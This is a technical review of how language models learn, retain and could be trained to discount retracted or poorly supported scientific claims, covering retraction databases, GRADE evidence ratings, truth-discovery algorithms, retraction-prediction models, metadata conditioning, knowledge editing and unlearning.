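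No experiment has varied the length or position of retraction notices in training text. Indirect evidence suggests that a label works better when it is part of the paper's own text. Thelwall's set of MDPI articles accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine full-text tests. But the label was in the prompt, not in the training text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags, which is closer to the situation in training, a tag at the end of a document had little or no effect on what the model learned. Their probe also failed to identify which tag a definition had carried. If models similarly don't retain which paper a finding came from, learning about the retraction won't change whether they treat the finding as true.

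Continued citation could also keep a retracted claim common in the training text. *Post retraction citations in context* (2017) describes a review article that a journal retracted for plagiarism ten months after publication. The article went on to receive more than 100 citations. The researchers could read 11 of the citing papers from 2015 and 2016, and all 11 cited it approvingly. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) lists unclear labels, hard-to-find notices and poor indexing among the reasons such citations continue.

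No one has tested whether these citations cause models to miss retractions. Thelwall and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between the attention a paper had received and the quality rating GPT-4o mini gave it. But attention includes both reports of the finding and reports of its retraction, which would push a model in opposite directions. A proper test would count each kind of report in a searchable training collection and compare their ratio with the model's answers.

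### What happens when a model is told?

A model that learns some evidence has been withdrawn must still judge what the remaining evidence supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with simple puzzles instead of journal articles. In one, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw the statement that B has priority.

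All ten open models chose correctly at first. After the chosen candidate lost its priority but still had the highest score, they kept the right answer in only 46.7% of cases on average. When another candidate had the highest score and the answer had to change, they were right 93.1% of the time. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, but some models still treated losing priority as disqualifying the candidate.

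In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistakenly rejected every claim after learning that the reports were reprints. A model could make a similar mistake with a retracted paper by rejecting a finding that other studies still support. A retraction warning can therefore correct one error and cause another, unless the model also considers the rest of the evidence.

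## Who or what could decide a claim's standing?

To train a model to weigh evidence, or to test whether it does, developers need claims already labeled by how well they are supported. These labels could come from institutions, such as journals and the committees that review medical research. They could also come from algorithms that compare what many sources assert, or from software that looks for flaws in the research.

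### Retraction databases

The blog Retraction Watch keeps the most comprehensive public database of retractions. It held more than 63,000 by February 2026, according to the library of Hamburg University of Technology (TUB, 2026). Crossref, a non-profit that manages permanent identifiers for papers, acquired the database in 2023 and made it free to use. Software can look up a paper there by its identifier, and the reference manager Zotero already does this for the papers in its users' libraries.

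The database gives each entry one or more of 111 reason codes. A code for unreliable data bears directly on whether a finding is true, while codes for plagiarised text or copyright claims do not. A code for compromised peer review means that nobody checked the work properly, so the finding is untested rather than refuted. A label that records only "retracted" would hide these differences.

Large batches of retractions also distort the data. Oppenlaender (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*. Of the 354 by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), 98.3% relate to one incident. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted about 8,000 papers that came from paper mills. The publisher MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) warns that such mass retractions may skew the overall figures. A model trained on these labels might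 mostly learn to recognise mass-produced papers.

The absence of a retraction is even less informative. Oppenlaender found that Elsevier had retracted 3.97 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320.02, about 80 times the rate. In Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*, Oppenlaender attributes such differences to editorial cultures and detection methods as well as misconduct. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high" and moves some removed papers to an archive closed to the public. A publisher that looks harder for bad papers will retract more of them. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, told The Scientist that the rise in retractions is a good thing because "the record is being cleaned up".

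If a fifth of the findings at two publishers were wrong, and both publishers retracted only wrong ones, 19.97% of the remaining findings would still be wrong at Elsevier's retraction rate and 17.4% at Hindawi's. Even under this generous assumption, the lack of a retraction is a very poor guide to whether a finding is true.

Publishers sometimes reverse a retraction too, so a retraction label needs a date and regular updates. The ten publishers' records include 98 reinstatements, 86 of them by Elsevier.

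### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies they can find on a question and assess them together. Many reviewers then use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the combined evidence for each outcome, such as deaths or days in hospital, as high, moderate, low or very low.

Randomised trials start with a high rating. Studies that only observe who received a treatment start with a low rating, because the people who received it may have differed from the others in ways that no statistical adjustment can remove. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers should then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

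- *Risk of bias*: the studies had flaws in design or conduct, such as letting those who measured the outcome know who had received the treatment.
- *Imprecision*: the range of plausible effects is too wide to support a conclusion.
- *Inconsistency*: the studies found different effects, and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
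- *Publication bias*: studies with unwelcome results probably remain unpublished.

The most detailed rules concern bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, tell reviewers to sort the studies into low and high risk, then check how much each group contributes to the pooled result. If high-risk studies dominate, for example with more than 65% of the statistical weight, reviewers usually pool all the studies and lower the rating. If low-risk studies contribute enough, reviewers leave the rating unchanged and compare the two groups' results. They use all the studies if the results agree and only the low-risk ones if they differ.

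A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia shows the effect of this rule. Six trials at high risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.41 days on average, while three trials at low risk found a reduction of 1.00 day. Counting trials would have favoured the larger estimate, but the reviewers based their conclusion on the three better trials, which had 1,288 patients compared with 359 in the other six.

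Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies. They consider raising it by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. An unmeasured difference between the groups could easily explain a small effect, but probably not a very large one. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

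A second reason to raise the rating is that larger doses produce larger effects. This can mislead when something else rises with the dose. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but heavier coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. (GRADE has a third reason, that any remaining bias would have worked against the observed effect. The simplified version by Guyatt and colleagues leaves it out as a ground for raising a rating, but takes the direction of bias into account when deciding whether to lower one.)

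Because of publication bias, independent sources are not always enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of these. They published only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 were presented as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 positive. Each article reported a separate trial, so removing copies would not have helped.

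GRADE comes closest to a direct measure of evidential standing, but it relies on judgement. Review teams disagree about whether one, two or three flaws put a study at high risk of bias, and Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know how often such flaws distort results. Studies have also found low agreement between people using Cochrane's tool for assessing bias. The ratings also go out of date, as Vladika and colleagues' 512 changed Cochrane verdicts show. GRADE was designed for the effects of treatments and similar interventions, so it has no ready-made labels for most claims in history, physics or the news.

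### Estimating truth and reliability together

*Truth discovery* algorithms can judge claims without a committee. They assume that reliable sources make true claims and that true claims come from reliable sources. Neither the sources' reliability nor the claims' truth is known in advance, so an algorithm guesses one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats until the estimates settle.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu described in 2008, was an early example. It starts by assuming that every website has the same reliability *t*, the probability that a claim on the site is true. If websites err independently, a claim is false only when all the sites that make it are wrong, so its confidence is

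1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)…

The algorithm then resets each site's reliability to the average confidence of its claims, and starts again. Two sites with a reliability of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.96, and five give 0.9997. Because sites often copy each other, these numbers are too high. TruthFinder therefore adds up −ln(1 − *t*) for all the sites that make the claim, where *t* is a site's reliability, and uses the total *σ* to calculate the confidence as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3*σ*)). This gives 0.72 instead of 0.96 for the two sites. (The full method also lets similar claims support each other.) The factor of 0.3, which is meant to correct for copying, is the same whether or not any of the sites copied.

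Later algorithms also take account of the sources that disagree. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, assume that each question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and each false answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. By Bayes' theorem, each source then casts a vote of

ln[*nA* ÷ (1 − *A*)]

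for its answer. An answer's score *C* is the sum of its votes, and its probability is e^*C* divided by the sum of e^*C* over all possible answers. The source's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers.

Suppose four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, each page has an accuracy of 0.6, and there are ten possible false answers. Each page's vote is worth 2.7, so "American" scores 10.8 and "Kenyan" scores 5.4, and the probability of "American" is 99.5%.

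At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages. The software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so they also estimated whether each page really contained the fact and gave doubtful extractions less weight. They could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's popularity. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm can therefore find accurate sources that few people link to.

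When the researchers set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of assuming 0.8 for every page, the average squared error of the main method's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also used Freebase to grade the results, which may exaggerate the gain. Still, a trusted starting point matters because an algorithm that gives every source equal weight at the start begins by taking a majority vote.

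### Five sources, two of them copies

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how copying makes these methods fail and how to correct for it. In its example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source A is right about everyone. D and E copied their lists from C, and E added another error.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
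| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Weighting the sources by reliability makes this worse. If every source starts with an estimated accuracy of 80% and there are ten possible false answers, each vote has a weight of 3.7, and Washington beats Google for Halevy by 11.1 to 7.4. The algorithm then raises its estimate of C's and D's accuracy to 99%, because they agree with the majority on everything, and lowers its estimate of A's to 41%. In the next round, Washington wins by 17.4 to 2.9. TruthFinder also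 accepts all of C's answers.

To detect copying, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look at which answers two sources share. Independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Let *ε* be the probability that an independent answer is false, and *c* the probability that a copier copied any given answer. The odds that one source copied from the other are then multiplied by

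- 1 + *cε*/(1 − *ε*) for each true answer they share,
- 1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε* for each false answer they share, and
- 1 − *c* for each answer on which they differ.

With *ε* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, these factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. If the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, they rise to about 23,000 to 1 for C and D, which share two true and three false answers. For A and B, which share three true answers and differ on two, the probability of copying falls below 2%.

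These calculations require knowing which answers are true, which the algorithm is trying to find out, so it alternates between estimating copying and estimating truth. It has to allow for copying from the start, because otherwise the copied answers win the first vote and the copiers appear to share only true answers.

The algorithm multiplies a source's vote by 1 − *cP*, where *P* is the probability that the source copied from another that the algorithm has already counted. In the example, Google wins the first round by 1.30 to 1.24. Once the algorithm accepts Google as the right answer, A and B look less like copies of each other, and Google wins the second round by 1.85 to 1.25. Washington's three votes are worth about 1 for C, 0.2 for D and 0.05 for E.

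After copies are discounted, the copied answer, BEA, still leads for Carey, where A and B disagree. It has 1.25 votes, while UC Irvine and AT&T have one each. But the algorithm now gets the other four researchers right, which makes A look the most accurate. When it also weights votes by accuracy, it gives the right answer for Carey from the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates are very close to the sources' true values.

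| Source | Answers that are correct | Estimate after one round, ignoring copying | Final estimate, allowing for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 41% | 97% |
| B | 60% | 21% | 61% |
| C | 40% | 99% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 99% | 40% |
| E | 20% | 79% | 21% |

The method also worked on real data from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. The researchers checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of the books. Weighting sources by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without checking for copies did worse than a majority vote.

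### When copy detection fails

Copy detection works best against sources that share many errors. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated groups trying to establish a falsehood against 25 other sources, 20 of them copiers. Even 1,000 members could not establish one false answer when they copied everything from each other, but six could when they copied only half of their other answers and varied the rest. Four were enough if they copied 80% of their answers from one source that was otherwise always right, though such a group needed more than 700 members to establish five falsehoods.

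A discredited scientific claim may often resemble the case with four members. The newspapers, textbooks and websites that repeat it may be accurate on most other subjects and share only this one error, so an algorithm would find little sign of copying. A citation trail, like the one Puy and colleagues followed for the irrigation figures, would be better evidence because it shows directly where each document got the claim.

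The method also assumes that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. This assumption fails when most experts independently accept a view that later evidence overturns. Because the method uses a single snapshot, it can't tell a shared error from a shared answer that used to be true. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report spreading from source to source. The order in which such reports appeared would help show who copied whom.

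The number of sources is another obstacle. The bookshop algorithm compares sources in pairs, and in 2015 Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues still considered copy detection across billions of web sources an unsolved problem, so their own accuracy scores treat copied pages as independent. Choosing an algorithm is also hard. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every case, and *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve methods, found that testing them on only a few known answers gives biased results.

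All these systems need claims that fit a simple form, such as a person paired with an employer. "This drug reduces fatigue" is harder to fit into such a form, because two studies may both support it but differ in the dose, the patients and the size of the effect. Truth discovery is therefore better suited to labelling facts about people, places and products than scientific findings.

### Looking for flaws in the work itself

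Software can examine the paper that reported a finding instead of counting the sources that repeat the finding. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a journal would retract a biomedical paper. The model's input was only the paper's title and abstract, plus metadata about the authors, their institutions and the journal. The researchers trained it on 10,000 papers, about a quarter of them retracted.

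The model's F1 score was 68.6 out of 100 on a general test and between 75.8 and 82.3 on papers about four cancers that were not in its training set. It averaged 76.2 over the five tests, compared with 66.9 for the best simpler classifier. Four models without this training averaged between 16.9 and 48.5. A program that called every paper retracted would have averaged about 47, so those four had learned little or nothing useful for the task.

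A model with a score of 68.6 would still produce many false alarms in practice, because 22.4% of the papers in the general test were retracted, far more than in the literature as a whole. If the model caught 68.6% of the retracted papers and was right about 68.6% of those it flagged, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the valid ones. Among 100,000 papers, 200 of them retracted, it would flag about 137 retracted papers and 9,000 valid ones.

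The model also relies partly on reputation. Its metadata includes the authors' citation records and the journal's rank, and adding this metadata improved the predictions. Chen and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to researchers from less established institutions, and found that reducing the bias tended to make the predictions worse. A persuasive explanation from the model is not separate evidence that its verdict is correct, because the researchers created training examples by telling another model the right answer and asking it to argue for that answer.

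Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, set a task closer to judging evidence. They used papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a critical error, such as a faulty proof. They kept only those where the author had described the error and a reader could find it in the manuscript. Five models each read 245 of these papers and listed up to five serious problems in each.

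OpenAI's o3 found the known error in 48% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11%. Claude reported no problems in about two-thirds of the papers, and did better when given the papers' source text instead of PDF files. The judges were o3 and a slightly later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an answer counted only if both accepted it. Gemini judged that o3 had found 80% of the errors, while o3 judged that it had found 50%. Both accepted about 30% of the problems that o3 reported.

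These models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably find more errors. But every paper in the test had a critical error, so the results don't show how often a model would report one in a sound paper. The models Thelwall tested reported clear errors in most valid articles. About four-fifths of the papers Zhang and Abernethy used were in mathematics or physics, where a reader can often check an argument line by line. They also left out errors that can't be found in the manuscript alone, such as unreliable raw data, so the test doesn't cover a fabricated clinical trial whose manuscript looks sound.

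Unlike the other methods, inspection by software doesn't depend on a claim's popularity or an institution's verdict. A faulty step in a proof is faulty however many people cite the theorem. Inspection is also the only one of these methods that could label a paper on the day it appears.

### How far should a model defer to experts?

Using labels from institutions means trusting the people who produce them. Goldman's *Experts* suggests five things a layperson can consider when experts disagree: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree, how other experts rate them, whether they have interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right. Goldman thinks the last may be the most useful, because people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check on the day whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

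Goldman argues that counting another expert adds no evidence if that expert is a follower who would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. The philosopher David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), replies that choosing whom to follow can itself take skill. A family doctor who accepts whatever a particular cardiologist recommends may have good reasons for trusting that cardiologist over another. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argues that people who rely on someone else's view may still watch for signs that it is wrong and take responsibility for defending it, in which case their agreement should count as some evidence.

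Goldman's formula can accommodate both replies, because followers who choose carefully or watch for errors are less likely to repeat a false claim. The dispute is then largely about how common such followers are. If a medical society reviews another's guideline before adopting it, its endorsement deserves some extra weight, while a website that republishes the guideline automatically adds none. A labelling system would miss this difference if it only counted endorsements, or if it discarded every endorsement that wasn't fully independent.

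A more serious objection is that whole institutions make mistakes or serve someone's interests. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and later changed its advice. Publishers decide whether to retract papers they published. Companies can withhold unfavourable trials. For example, Guyatt and colleagues cite a review in which the published data on the antidepressant reboxetine overstated its benefit over a placebo by up to 115%. If developers trained a model to accept official positions, it would repeat such errors to everyone who asked, and might be slow to respond to evidence against them.

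Defenders of deference can reply that institutions often have evidence that nobody else does. The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials, while a sceptic who relied on the journals would have missed 23 of them. A GRADE rating also comes with reasons, so outsiders can challenge a particular step without rejecting the whole conclusion. And the evidence available at the time can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. When researchers first proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, the evidence was thin, so a low rating would have been fair even though the claim was right. The institution would have been at fault only if it had kept the low rating after the trial results were available.

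These replies justify giving a lot of weight to institutions that publish their evidence and reasons, but less to official statements that give neither. Lackey draws a similar distinction in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), arguing that we should treat experts as advisers whose reasons we weigh, rather than as authorities whose word replaces our judgement.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should answer plainly factual questions from the evidence and reject unsupported claims. On disputed subjects, they should draw on reliable sources and give each view attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about official bodies. Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of a scientific or government body. Neither document includes a rating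 procedure like GRADE, so both leave much of the weighing to the model.

Whether a model should overrule an official body depends on how well it can judge the evidence. In Polzak and colleagues' 2025 test, even the best model often missed weaknesses that Cochrane's reviewers had noticed in the studies. A model at that level would usually do better to follow a recent systematic review than its own reading of the trials.

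## How could training take a claim's standing into account?

A list of claims labelled by their standing could come from a retraction database or systematic reviews, for example. A developer could use the list to filter the training text, label documents in it, correct a trained model, or check the sources behind an answer. Researchers have tried versions of all four, though mostly with labels for something other than how well a claim is supported.

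### Removing or down-weighting documents

Developers already filter pretraining text by quality. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. Its developers had a Llama model grade 410,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a simpler program to predict those grades, and kept pages that scored at least 3. A retracted trial would probably pass a filter like this, because it reads like any other journal article.

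Retracted papers get into training text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public training collection of scientific papers, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and 145 of 150 matches proved correct, so removing most of these papers would take little effort.

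Removing retracted papers from the training data leaves the articles that repeat their findings. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), Lou and colleagues found about 775,000 articles that cite some 50,500 retracted papers. Journals had retracted only 1.43% of the citing articles, so a filter that deletes every retracted paper would keep about 764,000 of them. Many mention the retracted work only in passing or criticise it, but others rely on it. If one retracted paper and 19 articles assert a claim and five articles correct it, deleting the paper lowers the share of documents asserting the claim from 80% to 79%.

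Errors in official documents also spread beyond the original. Gracia searched a sample of web pages for passages of European Union law that the EU had later corrected, and found at least 124 of the uncorrected versions. Of these, 113 were on sites other than the EU's own.

A developer could delete every document that mentions the retracted paper, but this would also delete the refutations. Most of the works that cite Wakefield's paper, for instance, criticise it. A model trained without them might never learn why the claim is wrong or that *The Lancet* retracted the paper. It would then be poorly prepared for a user who has heard the claim elsewhere. Deletion makes more sense for a finding that nobody is likely to ask about.

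Down-weighting is less drastic. The training procedure multiplies the penalty on some documents by a weight *w* below 1, so that they change the model less. If a share *f* of the documents assert a discredited claim and all of those get the weight *w*, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the claim a probability of

*wf* ÷ (*wf* + 1 − *f*).

If 90% of the documents assert a claim, giving those documents a weight of 1/9 lowers the model's probability for the claim to 50%, and lowering it to 10% takes a weight of 1/81. At that weight, the model also learns almost nothing else from those documents. The developer would also have to find every document that asserts the claim, and a retraction database lists only one of them.

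### Marking the useful text

Labeling documents keeps them in the training data and lets the model treat them differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a very simple label can have a large effect. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date and employer, and estimated how many bits of this information each model stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

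Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the text "junk", consisting of biographies drawn from 100 million other people. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but stored up to 20 times less useful information than they had without junk. When every useful biography began with one special token, the models stored half as much as without junk. With the token and 300 exposures, they stored as much as they had from 100 exposures without junk.

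Nobody told the models what the token meant. Memorising a person's details lowers the penalty only if that person comes up again, and the token shows which people will. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting Wikipedia's address in front of each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which sites are most informative.

However, the junk in this experiment was useless because each person in it appeared so rarely, not because it was false. It also never contradicted the useful text, because it was about different people. The token therefore separated frequently repeated facts from rare ones. When the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without the token. By this standard, a discredited claim that thousands of pages repeat would count as worth memorising.

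### Web addresses in pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web pages and larger models, with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name in front of each page. The model read the name but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. When they skipped this last stage, the model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests given without site names, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way.

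With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 across ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the names reduced the training text needed by a third. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But ordinary training on 240 billion tokens also raised it to 37.8, so the improvement could simply reflect a better model overall. Gao and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

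Replacing each site's name with a random string worked just as well (56.7), and so did using a two- or three-word topic that another model wrote for each page (56.6). The names seem to help by grouping similar documents, and the model needs no prior information about a site's reputation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are most useful, or may just organise what it learns more effectively, but they didn't test which.

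The model did learn differences between particular sites. Without worked examples, it scored 54.7% on common-sense questions when the prompt had no site name, 60.9% when it named a trivia site and 53.6% when it named 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This fits the persona account of Joshi and colleagues. A developer who put a reputable name in front of every question would run into the same limit.

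Neither study tested whether the model prefers the better-supported of two conflicting claims. Allen-Zhu and Li's text contained no conflicts, and Gao and colleagues measured general ability. The experiments described earlier, with tagged sources and invented newspapers, tested conflicting or false claims, but they used models finetuned on small sets of invented text.

### What the follow-ups add

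*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large, released model already trained with this method. Its developers put the content type, language, subject area and source in front of each training document to make training more efficient. None of the fields they list records whether a claim has held up.

Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of label in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With either the full web address or a detailed quality score in front of each page, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Rounding the score to three levels removed the benefit, and using the address and the detailed score together was no better than using just one. A label with only two values, such as "retracted" and "not retracted", may therefore not speed up training either, but it might still change what the model believes.

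They also tried putting the label after the page and training the model to predict it. In that position, the three-level score did raise the average slightly, from 46.7 to 47.1. Such a label, like the random tags at the end of a definition, comes too late to affect how the model reads the page. But training the model to predict "retracted" from a paper's text would teach it to recognise signs of unreliable work, as Chen and colleagues trained their retraction detector to do.

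Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars and found that those trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short, unlabeled prompt. They caught up when prompts were longer, but most questions from users are short and have no label.

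The closest test of competing answers concerns geography. The school year starts around September in much of the northern hemisphere but not in Australia, and a model may give the same answer for every country. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without a label before each article giving its web address, country and continent. It then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, naming the country only in the label.

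Changing the country shifted the 1-billion-parameter model towards the right answer in both places 6.0% of the time when it was trained without labels and 7.8% when it was trained with them. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 21.4% and 24.1%. Training with labels therefore raised the rate by two or three points, much less than using the larger model did. Each answer is correct in its own country, so the model only had to match an answer to a place. With a discredited claim, it would have to give the supported answer to everyone, including users who supply no label.

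### Correcting a trained model

Retractions and new guidelines keep arriving after training, and full retraining is expensive. *Knowledge editing* changes a model's parameters directly so that it gives a new answer about one subject, but it is hard to decide what else should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change, while the athlete's nationality should not. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), which used 11,427 facts from many fields, found that an edit can also disturb facts with no obvious connection to the one edited.

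Correcting a model's medical knowledge seems especially difficult. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested editing methods on material from medical entrance exams, including new clinical cases where the edited knowledge applies. Edits typically succeeded less than half the time, carried over poorly to the new cases and often damaged the model's existing knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues compared an advanced editing method with finetuning on invented documents. For the editing method, they broke each description of an invented world into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model one by one. The edits often changed one aspect of the model's answers without changing related ones, whereas training on varied documents usually changed both. Similarly, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that two models were better at applying new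 facts to related questions when they had learned the facts from background stories rather than from isolated statements.

A correction might therefore work best as a set of varied documents that explain why the journal retracted a paper, what the remaining evidence shows and what follows for related questions. The same method also implants falsehoods, though, so it helps only if the developer is right. The training can also affect unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the implanted fact too readily until the researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mixed in ordinary web pages.

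Finetuning can also change which of several stored answers a model gives, as Zhao and colleagues showed with outdated facts. Nobody seems to have tried this with retractions, by training a model on corrected answers about some discredited findings and testing it on others.

### Unlearning retracted claims

*Unlearning* aims to remove something from a model without retraining it, and is the closest published work has come to using retraction status as a training signal. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the retracted claims they had collected, with different wording in each set. They trained models to stop giving the retracted papers' answers to one set, then tested them on both sets. If a model had lost the claim itself, its answers to the other set should have changed too.

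Gradient difference makes the paper's answers less likely while training the model to keep answering other questions correctly. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the paper's answers as examples to avoid, and Paul and colleagues combined it with the same kind of training on other questions. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the paper's answer before and after this training, and their scores on a test of general knowledge.

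| Model and method | Trained on | Paper's answer, set 1 | Paper's answer, set 2 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, gradient difference | Set 1 | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8% → 58.9% |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference | Set 2 | 87.9% → 54.9% | 84.6% → 44.1% | 58.8% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | Set 1 | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% | 64.8% → 64.7% |
| Llama 3, NPO | Set 1 | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

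Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress particular wordings without removing the claim itself. The first and third rows fit this well, but in the second, much of the change carried over to the other questions. In the last row, the change carried over completely, but the model also lost almost 14 points of general knowledge. Its 12.8% is also suspiciously low, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing would have matched the paper more often. The model may have learned to avoid the paper's answers or stopped answering in the expected form.

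Even perfect unlearning would have the same drawback as deletion, because the model could no longer warn anyone about the claim. Journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism, so unlearning retracted papers would remove some true findings.

### Looking up a claim's status

A system that checks a database when it answers can take account of a retraction published that morning. Models also use such information well when they are given it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a label showing whether it was the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65%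 of the time.

The task was easy, since the label practically gives the answer. Gracia, who co-founded a company that makes such tools, also points out that the result doesn't show how a label would affect training. But it suggests that the larger models lacked the information rather than the ability to use it.

Asking a model to judge sources without such information may achieve much less. In a small trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of the pages it had retrieved before it rewrote its TruthfulQA answers. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain of about one question.

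Lookup fails if nothing prompts the system to check. When Gracia asked the five models about the corrected passages without showing them any text, only one of their 295 answers was a form of "I don't know", so a system that searches only when the model expresses doubt would rarely have searched. Elbadry and colleagues' probe for outdated facts would probably not help either, because nothing about a finding on green coffee and obesity suggests that a journal has retracted the paper behind it.

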